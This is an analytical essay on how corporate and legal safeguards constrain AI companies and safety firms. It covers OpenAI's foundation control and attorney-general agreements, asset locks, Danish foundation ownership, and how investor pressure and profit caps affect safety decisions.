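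On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, a much stricter rule than ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) law. Suppose that delaying a model for two months would cost $500 million and make a serious accident less likely. OpenAI's board would have to ignore that cost, which another PBC's board could weigh against the risk. But the agreement doesn't define where a safety question ends and a business question begins, and the board will usually decide that itself.

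The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model passes the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

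California's agreement is a contract that neither side can end alone, and the attorney general can take a dispute over it to court in San Francisco. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to sue, but not the power to veto the change.

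These powers are useful only if someone uses them. Weiss cites research by Eldar and Ørberg suggesting that attorneys general often supervise nonprofits weakly because they have few resources. An attorney general with two lawyers on the case would struggle to judge whether a new model is safe to release, but could easily tell whether OpenAI had given notice of a sale.

The main weakness is that the foundation's board can give up its controlling shares. Its directors owe their duties to the mission, so the attorneys general could challenge a decision to give them up for a bad reason. But the conditions required only two of the foundation's directors to be off the company's board by October 2026. The foundation had eight directors in February, so up to six could serve on both boards and would judge their own performance.

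Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The chair of the safety committee later testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. That is the kind of evidence Weissman found missing, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company refused.

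### Rules about assets

Some safeguards restrict what happens to a charity's property instead of who runs the company. Apollo's purchase of its nonprofit's intellectual property was one, but Apollo did not publish the price or name the firm that set it, so outsiders can't check the valuation as regulators could with Blue Cross plans. The purchase also doesn't restrict what Apollo does with the property now. Luthien had nothing to transfer, because its founders assigned their work directly to the PBC when they set it up. It dealt with its remaining grant money by talking to each funder.

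A British community interest company can trade and have shareholders, but a permanent "asset lock" forbids it to transfer property for less than full market value, except to a charity or another asset-locked body, or for the benefit of its community. Ordinary shareholders can receive no more than 35% of the profits available for dividends.

A public regulator enforces a community interest company's asset lock and can remove directors or go to court, although it describes its approach as light-touch. The company can become a charity or dissolve, but it can't become an ordinary company. If it dissolves, shareholders can get back what they paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to another asset-locked body. These restrictions make the status far harder to undo than that of a public benefit corporation (PBC), but they also make it unattractive to a venture fund that needs one investment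 to cover the losses on many others.

An asset lock protects a company's money better than its mission. A safety company could sell a monitor to a frontier developer at full price and keep the proceeds under the lock, while the developer shut the monitor down. The lock also can't stop staff from leaving, and they may be an evaluator's most valuable asset. Weiss describes a few deals in which large technology companies hired an AI startup's employees and licensed its technology without buying the company. A developer could do the same with a safety company and avoid both an asset lock and a veto over a sale.

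Ownership by a foundation can protect a company for longer, because a foundation has no investors waiting for it to sell. In Denmark, foundations control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Research by the economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues has generally found that Danish foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as comparable ones, carry less debt and survive longer. Thomsen and Henry Hansmann also found that such companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from their management. This finding favors less overlap between the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its company.

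These results suggest that a company can succeed without shareholders who want to get rich, but they don't show that foundations protect a mission. Profits are weak evidence of whether a safety company still does the work its customers can't see. A Danish government authority also supervises these foundations. American tax law prevents private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business's voting shares, with limited exceptions, so few American safety companies could copy the model exactly.

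### Power that charters don't control

Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues that safeguards like these leave out much of the power in a startup. The board may have the legal right to decide, but the company may depend on an investor's next payment, a technology company's computers or a famous founder. OpenAI's board had full formal control when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but almost all the employees threatened to quit, and three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats.

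Even a controller who cares only about the public might give in to an investor. In an example from Weiss, a startup has nearly run out of money, and its only investor will stop funding it unless it releases its product immediately, without a safety feature that would add 10 units to the product's value to society. The table shows what a public-spirited controller would do.

| Product's value without the feature | Value with the feature | Without pressure | Under pressure | Loss to society |
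|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Doesn't release it | Doesn't release it | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases it | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases it | Releases it without the feature | 10 |

In the bottom row, the controller gives in because a product worth 5 is better than none. More board seats wouldn't help, since the controller already has full authority and lacks only money.

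The example leaves out that the investor would lose its stake if the company closed. A controller with a reputation for refusing could therefore turn down the investor's demand and expect it not to carry out its threat. A binding rule could also help, because an investor gains little by pressing a founder who has no power to agree.

Anthropic's funding shows how investors can have influence without votes. Its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The pressure this creates depends on how badly Anthropic needs the money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but that it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A small evaluator with three months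 of cash would be in a weaker position, even with a better charter.

Limits on profit have a similar problem, because investors can benefit in other ways. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A frontier developer that owned part of a red-teaming company might not care about a cap on dividends if it learned about new attacks before its rivals did. OpenAI also reportedly did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Altman had a stake. Even when such deals are fair to both sides, they can give an insider reasons to favor growth, and a profit cap doesn't remove those reasons.

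A cap on payouts can even give an investor a reason to oppose a safety feature. Weiss imagines an AI company worth $100 million that is considering a feature equally likely to raise its value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million. An investor who owns half the company has a stake worth $50 million without the feature. With the feature and no cap, the investor would receive $60 million or $45 million, an average of $52.5 million, and would support it. If a cap limited the payout to $50 million, the average with the feature would be only $47.5 million, so the investor would have a financial reason to oppose it.

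People without a financial interest may not make better decisions. Weiss distinguishes between understanding a technology and understanding its effects on society, and expects founders to know more than outsiders about how their own product works. An independent director might block a safe product after wrongly suspecting that the founders' advice was self-interested. The opposite error is at least as worrying at a safety company, where an outsider might approve a monitor without realizing that it misses the behavior it was built to catch. Anthropic's trustees in October were experts in global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Trustees could hire technical advisers, but they would still have to know what to ask them.

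### Do imperfect safeguards still help?

Weiss concludes that these structures are fragile but not inherently defective. Defenders of the structures can reply that a breakable safeguard can still be useful by making drift slower, more public and more expensive.

Suppose a change of direction would earn a company's shareholders G million dollars. A safeguard has a 30% chance of stopping it, and attempting the change costs $4 million in legal fees, delay and departing staff whether or not it succeeds. On average, the shareholders would gain 0.7G − 4 million dollars, so they would not attempt a change worth less than about $5.7 million. If the safeguard stopped 90% of attempts, the threshold would be $40 million. Even an unreliable rule can therefore prevent changes worth a few million dollars, but it is much less likely to stop one worth billions.

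Many small changes never reach the board. A company can move two engineers from research to customer support, then another two, without anyone voting on it. Vetoes over a sale or a new charter won't prevent this kind of drift, but a mission director could detect it by asking every quarter how much staff time went to the work the company was founded to do.

OpenAI offers the best evidence for the defenders' reply. It removed the cap on investors' returns, but it left the nonprofit in control and accepted the mission-only rule on safety because it needed two attorneys general not to object. xAI appears to have needed no outsider's agreement to drop its public-benefit status, and it did so without announcing it. Whether someone outside the company has to consent to changing a commitment may matter more than how the commitment is worded.

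Weiss worries that investors will demand a lower price for shares in a company with unusual controls, or will invest elsewhere, leaving careful companies smaller than careless ones. He cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs from 2013 to 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. But few companies choose to be PBCs, so the low count doesn't show that investors avoid them. Apollo announced its mission seats together with a funding round that attracted more money than it could accept, so modest safeguards apparently didn't deter its investors. A full veto might have, and a founder with only one offer would have less power to insist on one.

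Safeguards can also do harm by making people less watchful. A customer might assume a mission director has checked a product, or a donor might stop asking questions once a company has a trust. Companies could give them better evidence by publishing how often mission directors or trustees objected to a decision and what the company did next.
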